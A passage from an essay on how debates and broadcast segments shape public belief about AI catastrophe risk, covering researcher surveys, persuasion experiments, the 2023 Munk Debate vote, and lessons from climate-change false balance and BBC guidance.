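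It is harder to say whether the segment misled the imaginary viewer Ruth, who lowered her estimate of the share of AI experts who think extinction is a real possibility from 70% to 50%. If "a real possibility" means a chance of at least 10%, the segment made her more accurate, since between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey held that view. If it means any chance above zero, her first estimate was better, since about a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave a 0% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Lowering an estimate of expert consensus is nearly always a mistake on climate change, but it may not be on AI.

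### Motions that hide the odds

A yes-or-no motion works well for a factual claim such as "Humans are warming the planet", but much less well for a probability. On the climate claim, scientists who accept the evidence vote yes, and the share who vote yes is a reasonable summary of expert opinion.

Suppose ten experts all put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%. All ten would vote against the motion "AI will cause human extinction" and for the motion "AI could cause human extinction". A reporter could describe the first vote as a unanimous rejection of the warnings and the second as a unanimous endorsement, although nobody had changed their mind. The first motion would also put someone at 40% on the same side as someone at 0.1%, although a government would act very differently depending on which of them it believed.

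The Munk debate's motion about an "existential threat" did not specify how large a chance counts as a threat, so two audience members could both have put the risk at 5% and voted on opposite sides. A motion that the risk is at least 5% would be much closer to the question that divides researchers.

### Is the usual format unfair?

Critics who think two-sided programmes overstate the warnings can point out that few researchers are nearly certain of catastrophe. No more than about one in twenty respondents in 2023 put the chance above 70%, so a guest who says 95% represents very few researchers. Far more would agree with a guest who says 0.1%. Giving the two guests equal time makes one of the most extreme views in the field look as if half the field holds it. The best reply is that the people at 95% may have studied the problem harder than most of the researchers surveyed, and so could be right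 even though few share their view.

Others think the format overstates the doubts, and that a guest who dismisses the danger should not get half the time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. But researchers who call the threat significant may still disagree about how likely it is. The 2025 paper bases its claim of consensus partly on a finding that 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so 62% gave less. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* also don't show how many colleagues would have refused to sign.

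Some argue that inviting two opposed guests is fair because experts are divided. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about whether AI that improves itself would lead to runaway progress, a central step in many of the warnings. Their disagreement supports holding a debate, though not necessarily between the two most extreme people available.

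Each view is right about a different claim.

| Claim under debate | Researchers who agree | Effect of one guest on each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 78% (Field) | Overstates the doubts |
| The risk of an outcome as bad as extinction is at least 10% | 38% to 51% (Grace and colleagues) | Roughly fair |
| Extinction or something similar is almost certain | About 5% at most (Grace and colleagues) | Overstates the warning |

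Most segments switch between these claims without distinguishing them. The guest giving the warning argues for the third, the sceptic attacks it, and viewers may conclude that the first is also in doubt.

A presenter could prevent some of this with a weight-of-evidence statement based on the figures above, such as "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5% or more, but their answers ranged from 0% to 100%." This takes about twelve seconds to say. Its main weakness is that the survey predates AI systems that can do days of programming or prove famous conjectures.

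Producers who ask a chatbot for the figure may wrongly conclude that experts agree. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the median was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' estimates varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did.

### The views that two sides leave out

Many respondents to the 2023 survey were both hopeful and worried about AI. 68% thought that good outcomes from AI able to outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimists who saw a serious risk, several times as many as those who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 70% or above.

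Some positions also can't be expressed as a p(doom). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan say they think AI will transform society and keep improving fast, perhaps by automating its own research, but they expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remake society and the belief that existing institutions can cope as they are, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. A debate about extinction would group them with the sceptics, including people who think AI is mostly hype.

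Neither guest in an argument about extinction has much reason to mention smaller AI disasters, either. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median member of the public gave a 35% chance.

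## What happens to belief when people hear arguments about AI catastrophe

People who read or hear an unopposed argument that AI could cause a catastrophe usually become slightly more concerned. A rebuttal seems to shrink that increase and may reverse it, though the evidence for this is much weaker. Most of the evidence comes from studies and events about AI. But only one of the events, the Munk Debate of June 2023, had people who give the warning debate people who reject it and then asked the audience what it believed, and its closing vote broke down.

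### Headlines with no reply

The largest study, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), used the least confrontational material. It consisted of three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the quality of the writing should have been similar across topics.

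The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's length. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31, or about 3% of its length. This last increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons.

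These people's p(doom) may not have gone up. They were asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone can become convinced that AI could wipe out humanity without thinking that it will. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi saw that this question might be mixing different judgements. They added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter, but the clearest result still comes from the original question.

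They mainly wanted to test the common complaint that catastrophe warnings distract people from the harms AI is doing now. If that were true, readers of the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups in each test.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
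| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction from what the complaint implies. The exception, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, was not quite significant after the correction and did not recur with a larger sample. Only the first difference was clearly significant after the correction, so if anything the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of doing ordinary damage too. All the groups in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

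The results support little more than what Hoes told the University of Zurich, which is that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if the public can worry about both kinds of risk at once, a regulator with 20 staff has to decide what they work on.

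### Whole articles, and the gap between belief and action

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 97 Americans about AI before and after they read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. The readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe.

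Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. Here the two explanations were that views changed and that they didn't. The answers on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. The answers on safety testing were about 37 times as likely, which is still strong evidence.

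The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to a catastrophe warning, that humans may lose control of AI. That is surprising after three articles about disaster, but the test was weak. It involved only 97 people, and the questions about control changed between the first survey and the second, so differences between the questions could have hidden a real change in belief. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones, although another 718 people in the same study read neutral articles about AI and would have made a natural comparison group.

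Some of the 718 participants read versions that described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and makes decisions, and others read versions without that language. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. So what a text says about AI probably matters more than whether it makes AI sound like a person, at least over one sitting.

Greater concern also may not lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. The team, which included people from the Seismic Foundation, wants more public pressure for AI regulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

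They explain the result partly by people's tendency to defend themselves against reminders of death, which leads them to "minimize, avoid, or reject" the message. Such defensiveness would leave belief unchanged or lower it, but Hoes and Gilardi's readers rated the danger higher after seeing extinction stories. A simpler possibility is that people partly accept the warning and can't think what they would do about it.

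### Arguments with the replies printed underneath

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who led the 2023 survey of researchers, and Nathan Young ran a small, informal study that comes closer to a debate. They asked roughly 570 Americans to estimate the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again.

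At first, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument. They were puzzled when people who had called an argument fairly compelling lowered their estimates of the risk. They removed the counterarguments, and in the main round of about 500 people, slightly more estimates rose than fell.

| What people read | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument with counterarguments (40 people) | 17.5% | 52.5% | 30% |
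| Argument alone (about 500 people) | 20% | 15% | 65% |

The share of people whose estimate rose was almost the same in both rows. The counterarguments seem to have mainly lowered the estimates of people who would otherwise not have changed them. If that pattern held on television, an opponent would mostly give unconvinced viewers a reason to worry less than they did before the program, rather than stop the warning from persuading others.

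This result comes from a very small sample of 40 people, of whom 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. If each of those 28 people had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in 80, so the fall itself is unlikely to be luck. The comparison between the rows is less reliable, because Grace and Young changed the survey between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not. They also found that people changed their estimates much more often when answering with a slider, because it is hard to hit the same number twice, so details of the questionnaire could account for some of the difference.

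In the main round, reading a single written argument raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points, from 24%. The median beforehand was 11%. More people raised their estimates than lowered them, but even that difference could be luck, since a split of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in 15.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Readers rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked ninth at raising their estimates. When people are asked whether an argument is compelling, they apparently judge whether it seems true or well put, and they may do the same when a broadcaster asks who won a debate.

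The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, probably because it suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%. A reader who began at 11% or 24% would sensibly lower their estimate on learning that. This explanation makes the result less discouraging for people who rely on the 2023 extinction statement. But a presenter who reads out the median from the 2023 survey may reassure more viewers than they alarm.

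### A talk with a questioning moderator

At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI would cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him on stage for about 35 minutes, and the audience questioned him for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

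The audience did hear objections, but they came from a moderator who wasn't trying to beat the speaker, Soares, who could answer each one. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. In Kestin and Soares's figures, people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

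| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Rose | Fell | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The fall among the self-described experts came from two people, so it is weak evidence.

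Before the event, newcomers gave about the same estimates as everyone else, but by the end they were more worried than the people who had known the arguments for years. Perhaps those people had already taken the arguments into account, and the newcomers were catching up. Or perhaps newcomers don't hold firm views and agree with whoever has just spoken well, in which case an able opponent could have made them less worried. The survey results fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for television, where most viewers will be newcomers.

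The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates also rose, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the audience as a whole. A real debate might well have lowered their confidence, since hearing both sides tends to make people less confident, as Koehler and his colleagues found with legal cases.

Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the paper, so he had an interest in the result and helped decide what to measure. The survey was anonymous and the paper describes its weaknesses openly, but an independent study would be more convincing. The study had no comparison group of people who stayed at home or heard a different talk. Soares also had no opponent on stage, so the result can't show how one would have affected the audience's beliefs.

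The size of the change is also uncertain. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40% to 60%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. A move from 59% to 61% therefore counted as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counted as no change. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so a person who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think catastrophe is much less likely than that.

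### The Munk Debate

The Munk Debate is the only well-known case in which leading researchers argued for and against the warning of AI catastrophe and the audience voted before and after. It sold out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then the debate moved to about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements.

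Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, called the 92% figure extraordinary and possibly a record.

At the end, the voting system failed. The screen showed 61% for and 39% against without explanation, which may have been due to a fault or a small number of votes. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, but there was no obvious majority. The organisers then asked the audience to vote by email.

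The final figures also differ between accounts. In its announcement on 28 June, Munk Debates (2023) put the change at 3%, which would leave support at 64%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the week after the debate, reported a 4% gain for the sceptics, which would leave support at 63%. The announcement did not give the number of ballots.

It also said that only 3% of the audience "changed their opinions", which doesn't follow from the totals. If 20% had switched to the sceptics and 17% had switched the other way, the totals would have moved by only three points, even though 37% of the audience had changed sides. With 92% of the audience open to persuasion, many people may have moved in each direction.

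### Why the second ballot misleads

An email ballot counts only the people who reply. If opponents of the motion were slightly more likely to send in a second vote, the ballot would show a swing against the motion even if nobody in the hall had changed their mind.

| | Supporters | Opponents | Support for the motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the hall | 670 | 330 | 67% |
| Share who return the second ballot | 60% | 68% | |
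| Second ballots | 402 | 224 | 64% |

That reproduces the official result exactly, even if nobody changed their mind. To get the 61% that appeared on the screen, opponents would need to be about 30% more likely than supporters to vote. Opponents may have been more eager to vote because a minority that felt its side had done well might want that recorded.

The same problem could hide a large change. If support in the hall had really fallen to 58%, and 68% of supporters and 53% of opponents had returned their ballots, the count would again have been 64%. A nine-point drop in support for the warning would have been measured as three points.

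Even a perfect count could mislead, because the side with more supporters has more people who can switch. Suppose everyone voted twice, and one person in ten on each side switched. The motion would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67% to 63.6%. The sceptics would win the debate, although each side had persuaded the same proportion of its opponents. Equal rates of switching would hurt any motion that starts with a majority, and they match both of the reported Munk results about as well as the difference in ballots does.

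A vote also captures a change in belief only if the person votes differently afterward. Someone whose estimate of the risk moved between 4% and 30%, in either direction, might have voted the same way both times.

Staged debates on other subjects suggest that three points is a small change. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied 108 American debates held by Intelligence Squared, a series with similar rules. In 30% of the debates, the two sides' changes differed by less than ten points. The Munk Debate would have been among these close debates, since one side gained three points and the other lost three, a difference of six.

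Winning a debate of this kind partly reflects skill at debating. Zhang and colleagues found that winners took up more of their opponents' points, usually to challenge them, while losers kept more to their prepared points. But *Winning on the Merits* (2017), which used the same debate series, could predict outcomes partly from how strong each side's topics were. It also noted that these audiences are better educated than those of most public debates, and the same may be true of people who buy tickets to hear four professors discuss AI.

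Who votes can affect a debate's result more than what the speakers say. In another Intelligence Squared debate, on whether AI will live up to its promise, 30% of the audience initially sided with the AI sceptics, 41% opposed them and 29% were undecided. The sceptics won the live vote, ending with more than half of it, but lost the online vote 87 to 57, Vice reported. This debate was about AI's benefits, not extinction.

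Later debates about catastrophe have not produced better evidence. Liron Shapira's audience voted only on when to change challengers. In *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, an organiser of a student debate at University College London recalls that about two-thirds of the audience raised their hands when a speaker asked who thought AI was an existential risk, but nobody asked them again at the end.

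Kestin and Soares avoided the worst of the turnout problem by matching each person's two answers. Otherwise, their comparison would have included 40 people who filled in only the first survey and 24 who filled in only the second. The results could still be biased, because the people who left early may have been the least impressed. Even so, Munk Debates could have used the same method to find out how many people changed sides, just by putting a number on each ballot.

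### What the two sides thought they were debating

Viewers who analysed the Munk debate afterwards mostly complained that the speakers had talked past one another. The motion allowed this because it didn't specify whether "threat" meant the danger if nobody took precautions or the danger that would remain after people had taken them.

LeCun argued that AI would be safe because engineers would make it safe, and that nobody would be foolish enough to build a dangerous system. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to recognise the threat so that they would work to prevent it. Two audience members could have agreed that careless development would be deadly and that developers would be careful, and still voted on opposite sides.

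The motion also set no time frame. Much of the argument was about whether dangerous AI was 5, 20 or many more years away, and whether language models would lead to it. Mitchell thought such systems were not coming in the foreseeable future. That would be a reason to vote against a motion about an imminent threat, but a threat 50 years away can still be existential. Some viewers also noticed that nobody explained "existential" until well into the debate, after the first vote. People who had taken it to mean something like "very serious" might have changed their vote when they learned that it meant extinction, without changing their minds about how dangerous AI was.

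At other times the speakers drifted into policy, such as whether companies should publish their models or governments should slow research. Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from misinformation and bias. Even if that is correct, it has no bearing on whether the motion is true. Hoes and Gilardi later tested this claim on the public and did not find consistent support for it.

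LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun expected human-level AI, perhaps within 20 years, and thought people would control it. Mitchell thought it was too far off for control to be much of a question. This difference may have helped their side, because an audience member who found either one convincing had a reason to vote no. It could also have made LeCun seem moderate, since his position fell between Mitchell's and that of Bengio and Tegmark, who supported the motion. Bengio and Tegmark made much the same case as each other, so anyone who rejected it had no second reason to vote yes.

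Viewers disagreed about who had argued badly, largely according to what they already believed. One viewer who feared AI catastrophe thought Mitchell was dismissive when she called the other side's concerns ungrounded speculation, and that she relied on rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. A sceptic found this acceptable but objected to Tegmark, who kept asking his opponents for probabilities and used words like "alignment" that meant little to outsiders. The sceptic thought Bengio was the best of the four because he was calm, admitted his uncertainty and focused on people misusing AI.

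At least one viewer also misunderstood a number. Bengio mentioned a range of 10% to 50%, and a sympathetic viewer who wrote a careful summary recorded it as Bengio's estimate of the existential risk. Bengio had to correct this, because the range came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop and was about the arrival of superhuman AI. If a sympathetic viewer with a recording could make that mistake, many people in the hall probably did.

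### What opponents do to belief

The audience's average estimate rose by six points after the Harvard talk, which had no opponent, while support fell by three or four points at the Munk Debate, which had two. If the two results are comparable, the opponents seem to have reduced the warning's effect by about ten points.

That subtraction is meaningless because the Harvard figure is an average probability, while the Munk figure is the share of people who chose one side of an ambiguous motion. The events were also nearly three years apart, with different speakers and audiences, and the Munk figure may not reflect any change of mind.

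The AI Impacts study makes a fairer comparison, and its results also suggest that people believe the warnings less when they see a reply. This is to be expected, since a competent opponent gives the audience reasons for doubt that they may not have thought of. The evidence can't establish how big the effect is, or whether a debate leaves people less worried than if they had seen nothing. The only evidence that it might comes from the 40 people who read counterarguments, and they read a list on a screen, whereas in a studio debate the person giving the warning can respond.

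For the same reason, no AI study separates the effect of an opponent's arguments from the effect of the opponent's presence. A viewer might become less worried because LeCun gave a good reason to think that people will control AI, or because an eminent scientist was plainly not worried. The first would be a sensible response to evidence, while the second would be closer to the distortion Koehler found, in which people treat one dissenter as representative of a whole field.

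### The missing experiment

A randomised test could answer most of this. Researchers would film someone giving a catastrophe warning and then make several versions of the programme, using the same footage of the warning in each. Each participant would see one version, chosen by chance:

- a film about something else
- the warning, with a host who asks the guest to explain it
- the warning, with a host who raises the main objections
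- the warning, with an opponent who makes the same objections in the same words

Audience votes have no equivalent of the first version, the unrelated film. Suppose its viewers put the risk of extinction at 12% on average, while viewers of the warning put it at 18% with a helpful host and 14% with an opponent. The opponent would have removed two-thirds of the warning's effect, and the warner could fairly complain. But the debate would still have left people more worried than no programme at all, so the warner would have been right to accept the invitation.

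Comparing the last two versions separates the effect of the objections from the effect of who makes them. If viewers respond only to the arguments, a host and an opponent who say the same thing should have about the same effect. If the opponent lowers belief more, part of the drop comes from seeing two experts in conflict.

Researchers would need several warners and several opponents, or they might learn only which speaker is more likable. They should keep everyone polite, at least at first, so that hostility doesn't confuse the result. They should also ask about all five outcomes separately, let people enter any probability, and say exactly what counts as a catastrophe and by what date. Asking again a month later would show whether any change in belief lasted.

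The test would be feasible. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 for the four versions, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on Cohen's *d*. Detecting an effect half that size would take nearly 6,300 people in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their headline research.

Debate organisers could run a cheaper version at their own events. They could give every ticket holder a numbered ballot and ask a random half of the audience to vote after the opening speech for the motion, and the other half at the end. The difference between the two halves would be an estimate of how much the rest of the debate changed belief, provided that nearly everyone votes before leaving.

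## What climate and pandemic coverage show

American newspapers largely stopped treating the cause of climate change as an open question in the mid-2000s, but the BBC was still correcting its interviewers in 2018. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the evidence changed so fast that editors often couldn't tell which experts would later look like outliers. None of the studies in this section concerns AI, and rules that suit coverage of climate change could easily work badly for warnings of AI catastrophe.

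### When most coverage was balanced

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) made false balance a standard complaint about science news. Its sample was every sixth news story on global warming published in the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal between 1988 and 2002. There were 636 stories in the sample, and 340 of them dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

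| How the article treated the human contribution | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 52.7% |
| Gave both views but stressed the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Gave both views but stressed the doubts | 6.2% |
| Gave only the view that people contribute | 5.9% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They counted the balanced articles as biased and judged the articles in the second row closest to what scientists were saying.

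In 1988 and 1989, the great majority of articles stressed the human contribution to global warming, and George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect while campaigning for president. Balanced coverage became dominant in 1990. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the change to politics, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became influential and government officials replaced scientists as the most quoted sources.

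In 1998, someone leaked a plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit scientists who shared the industry's view and train them in public relations. The plan included $600,000 for media relations and measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Reporters who sought comment from both sides to be fair helped raise that percentage.

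It is harder to say when balance became false. Boykoff's later study of television, *Lost in translation* (2007), starts its count in 1995 because he thought scientists' agreement became clear that year. If so, a reporter who gave both sides equal space in 1991 may have described the field fairly. A producer deciding how to treat AI now faces the same problem without hindsight.

Television coverage was even more balanced than newspaper coverage. Boykoff sampled 115 of the 213 segments on climate change that ABC, CBS and NBC broadcast on their evening news from 1995 to 2004. He judged that 69% gave the two views roughly equal attention, 28% presented the human contribution as significant and 3% presented it as negligible. Adding 28 segments from CNN raised the balanced share to 70%, and the share did not clearly decline over the decade. ABC, CBS and NBC each covered the subject only about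 seven times a year, so a viewer misled by one segment might not have seen another for weeks.

The 2004 study also found that 78% of the newspaper articles that discussed action balanced caution and urgency. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepts that the papers covered the science badly but objects to confusing scientific findings with views about what people ought to do. This is a good objection, because scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether governments should impose compulsory cuts also depends on costs and fairness. Reporting several views on that question is ordinary political journalism.

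Neither study asked audiences what they believed. An earlier Inkstain post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), pointed out that Americans had repeatedly told pollsters they accepted the scientific view, despite years of balanced articles. In experiments such as Imundo and Rapp's, reading a contrarian lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, which suggests that the coverage did some harm. But such experiments can't show how much it changed national opinion.

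### The retreat of balance

Balanced articles fell from more than a third of American newspaper articles on climate change in 2003 to about 3% in 2006, according to a follow-up study by Boykoff cited in *Beyond false balance* (Brüggemann and Engesser, 2017).

A much larger count confirms the change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) covers a sample of 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that conveyed a view on the cause of climate change, 90% presented human activity as a significant cause. Another 5.6% gave human and natural causes equal weight, and 4.2% treated the human contribution as negligible.

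The newer sample includes letters and editorials, which the older one left out, and drops the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal. But both samples include the New York Times and the Washington Post, where balanced articles made up only 6.9% and 3.9% of relevant coverage in the later period. Differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Accuracy still varied with events and between newspapers. The share of accurate articles fell to its lowest, 82%, in 2010, after hackers released emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and contrarians presented them as a scandal. It was highest in 2015, at 96%. In three conservative papers, Canada's National Post, Australia's Daily Telegraph and Britain's Daily Mail, 71% to 73% of articles were accurate, compared with 95% or more in the Toronto Star and the Guardian.

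McAllister and colleagues think it is time to stop making blanket statements that balanced coverage still dominates. Other researchers had cited the 2004 study 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. But McAllister and colleagues also note that opponents of climate policy have moved from denying the science to attacking particular remedies. An article that accepts human-caused warming would count as accurate even if it quoted someone who calls every remedy unaffordable.

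Brewer and McKnight's *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate* cites earlier research on cable channels, which found that Fox News dismissed climate change much more often than CNN or MSNBC did. Viewers who chose one channel could therefore get a one-sided picture without watching a falsely balanced debate.

### Contrarians who stayed in the news

Journalists kept mentioning and quoting climate contrarians after they stopped giving both sides equal weight. Brüggemann and Engesser analysed 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They looked for challenges to the claims that the planet is warming, that people are the main cause, that the results will be harmful and that emissions must fall. Only 2% to 4% of articles challenged any given claim, but almost a fifth mentioned or quoted a contrarian,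 significantly more than quoted the IPCC.

More than 69% of the articles that featured contrarians also criticised them, usually while quoting them. Brüggemann and Engesser call this dismissive quotation. In their example, a Guardian blog post quotes the British MP Peter Lilley joking that he was "the token denialist". Lilley was one of three MPs who had voted against a climate law that 600 supported. The post later calls the sceptics "a fringe within a fringe".

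Writers who sided with contrarians tended not to quote them, probably because a columnist who shares a view can state it directly. Christopher Booker of the Daily Telegraph wrote 48% of the 77 British articles that challenged the consensus. One prolific writer can distort the count, as also happened with Swedish opinion articles on AI.

Quoting climate deniers dismissively is better than false balance because it shows readers which side the evidence supports, but it also keeps the quarrel at the centre of the story. Brüggemann and Engesser complain that journalists paid so much attention to "warners vs. deniers" that they neglected more relevant debates about climate change. Their study didn't survey readers, so it is unclear whether people remembered the dismissal or only the disagreement.

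Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians*, compared how often climate scientists and contrarians appeared in the media. They listed 386 prominent contrarians, including speakers at sceptics' conferences and people profiled by DeSmog, a project that documents climate disinformation. They searched about 100,000 English-language articles for these names and those of the 386 most-cited climate scientists. The table gives the number of articles featuring each group.

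| People and sources compared | Contrarians | Scientists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 386 on each side, all sources | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| 386 on each side, 30 mainstream sources | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published researchers on each side, all sources | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| 224 published researchers on each side, 30 mainstream sources | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The paper's best-known finding, that contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, comes from the first row. But the contrarian list included politicians and business people, while the scientists were listed because other researchers cited their papers. Politicians would be in the news more than scientists on almost any subject. The last row compares more similar groups, and there the scientists lead by 38%.

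The scientists' lead in media appearances is still small given the difference in expertise, since other researchers had cited the 224 scientists' work 7.6 times as often as the contrarians'. However, the appearance counts include only who appeared, not how they were portrayed, so an article that quoted a contrarian to dismiss him would add to the contrarians' total.

### How the BBC changed its rules

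A newspaper reporter can add a sentence explaining that a contrarian is wrong, but a live interviewer has to know this already and say so on the spot. This may be why the BBC found the problem so hard to fix.

The BBC Trust, which then oversaw the broadcaster, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to assess the BBC's science coverage. The resulting *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011) praised most of it. Jones's main complaint was that programme makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". His examples were claims about the safety of the MMR vaccine and of genetically modified crops, and about whether man-made climate change exists.

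The BBC had already reworded its guidelines in 2010 to ask programme makers to consider "due weight", which means giving some views more prominence than others. After the review, it agreed to appoint a science editor for BBC News, set up a forum for science programme makers and train staff in impartiality. The Trust told programme makers to make clear to audiences what was established fact and what was opinion. It also insisted that they not exclude critics, because experts are sometimes wrong.

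The review also revealed the opposite weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London analysed coverage from the summers of 2009 and 2010 and found that only a minority of items included any caution about scientific claims. For three-quarters of broadcast news items about research, the institution behind the story had issued a press release. The same broadcaster could therefore let a guest dispute settled science on one programme and repeat a laboratory's announcement almost unquestioned on another.

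New rules did not immediately change the interviews. In March 2014, Jones accused BBC News of ignoring his findings and repeating its mistakes, as Ponsford (2014) reported in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*. By July, nearly 200 senior staff had attended workshops on due weight, according to North Coast Voices' *Excerpt from BBC Trust Conclusions on the Executive Report on Science Impartiality* (2014).

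The BBC's biggest embarrassments over climate coverage came from interviews on the radio programme *Today* with Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group. The BBC's own complaints unit censured the 2014 interview. EcoWatch's *BBC climate change reporting guidelines* recounts that when Lawson returned in August 2017, the interviewer failed to challenge his claim that temperatures had not risen in the past decade. In April 2018, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom ruled that *Today* had broken the rules by not challenging him sufficiently.

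Five months later, the BBC sent its journalists a four-page crib sheet and offered them an hour's training. Hickman (2018) published the crib sheet's main points in *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change*. In it, the BBC admitted that it got climate coverage "wrong too often" and told staff that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". It compared deniers to someone disputing the score of a football match after the final whistle.

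The crib sheet allowed contrarians to contribute to debates about how fast and how severely the climate will change, or about what governments should do. Even an outright denier could occasionally appear if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged the claims. Journalists also had to tell the audience whom a speaker represented, whether the speaker had scientific authority and, potentially, who funded the organisation.

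This is a better rule than counting guests, because it judges each claim separately. The programme could fairly have let Lawson argue about energy prices but should have stopped him on temperatures. The crib sheet came seven years after Jones's review, and only after a regulator's ruling. Nobody seems to have tested whether the change affected what listeners believe.

### One hundred guests

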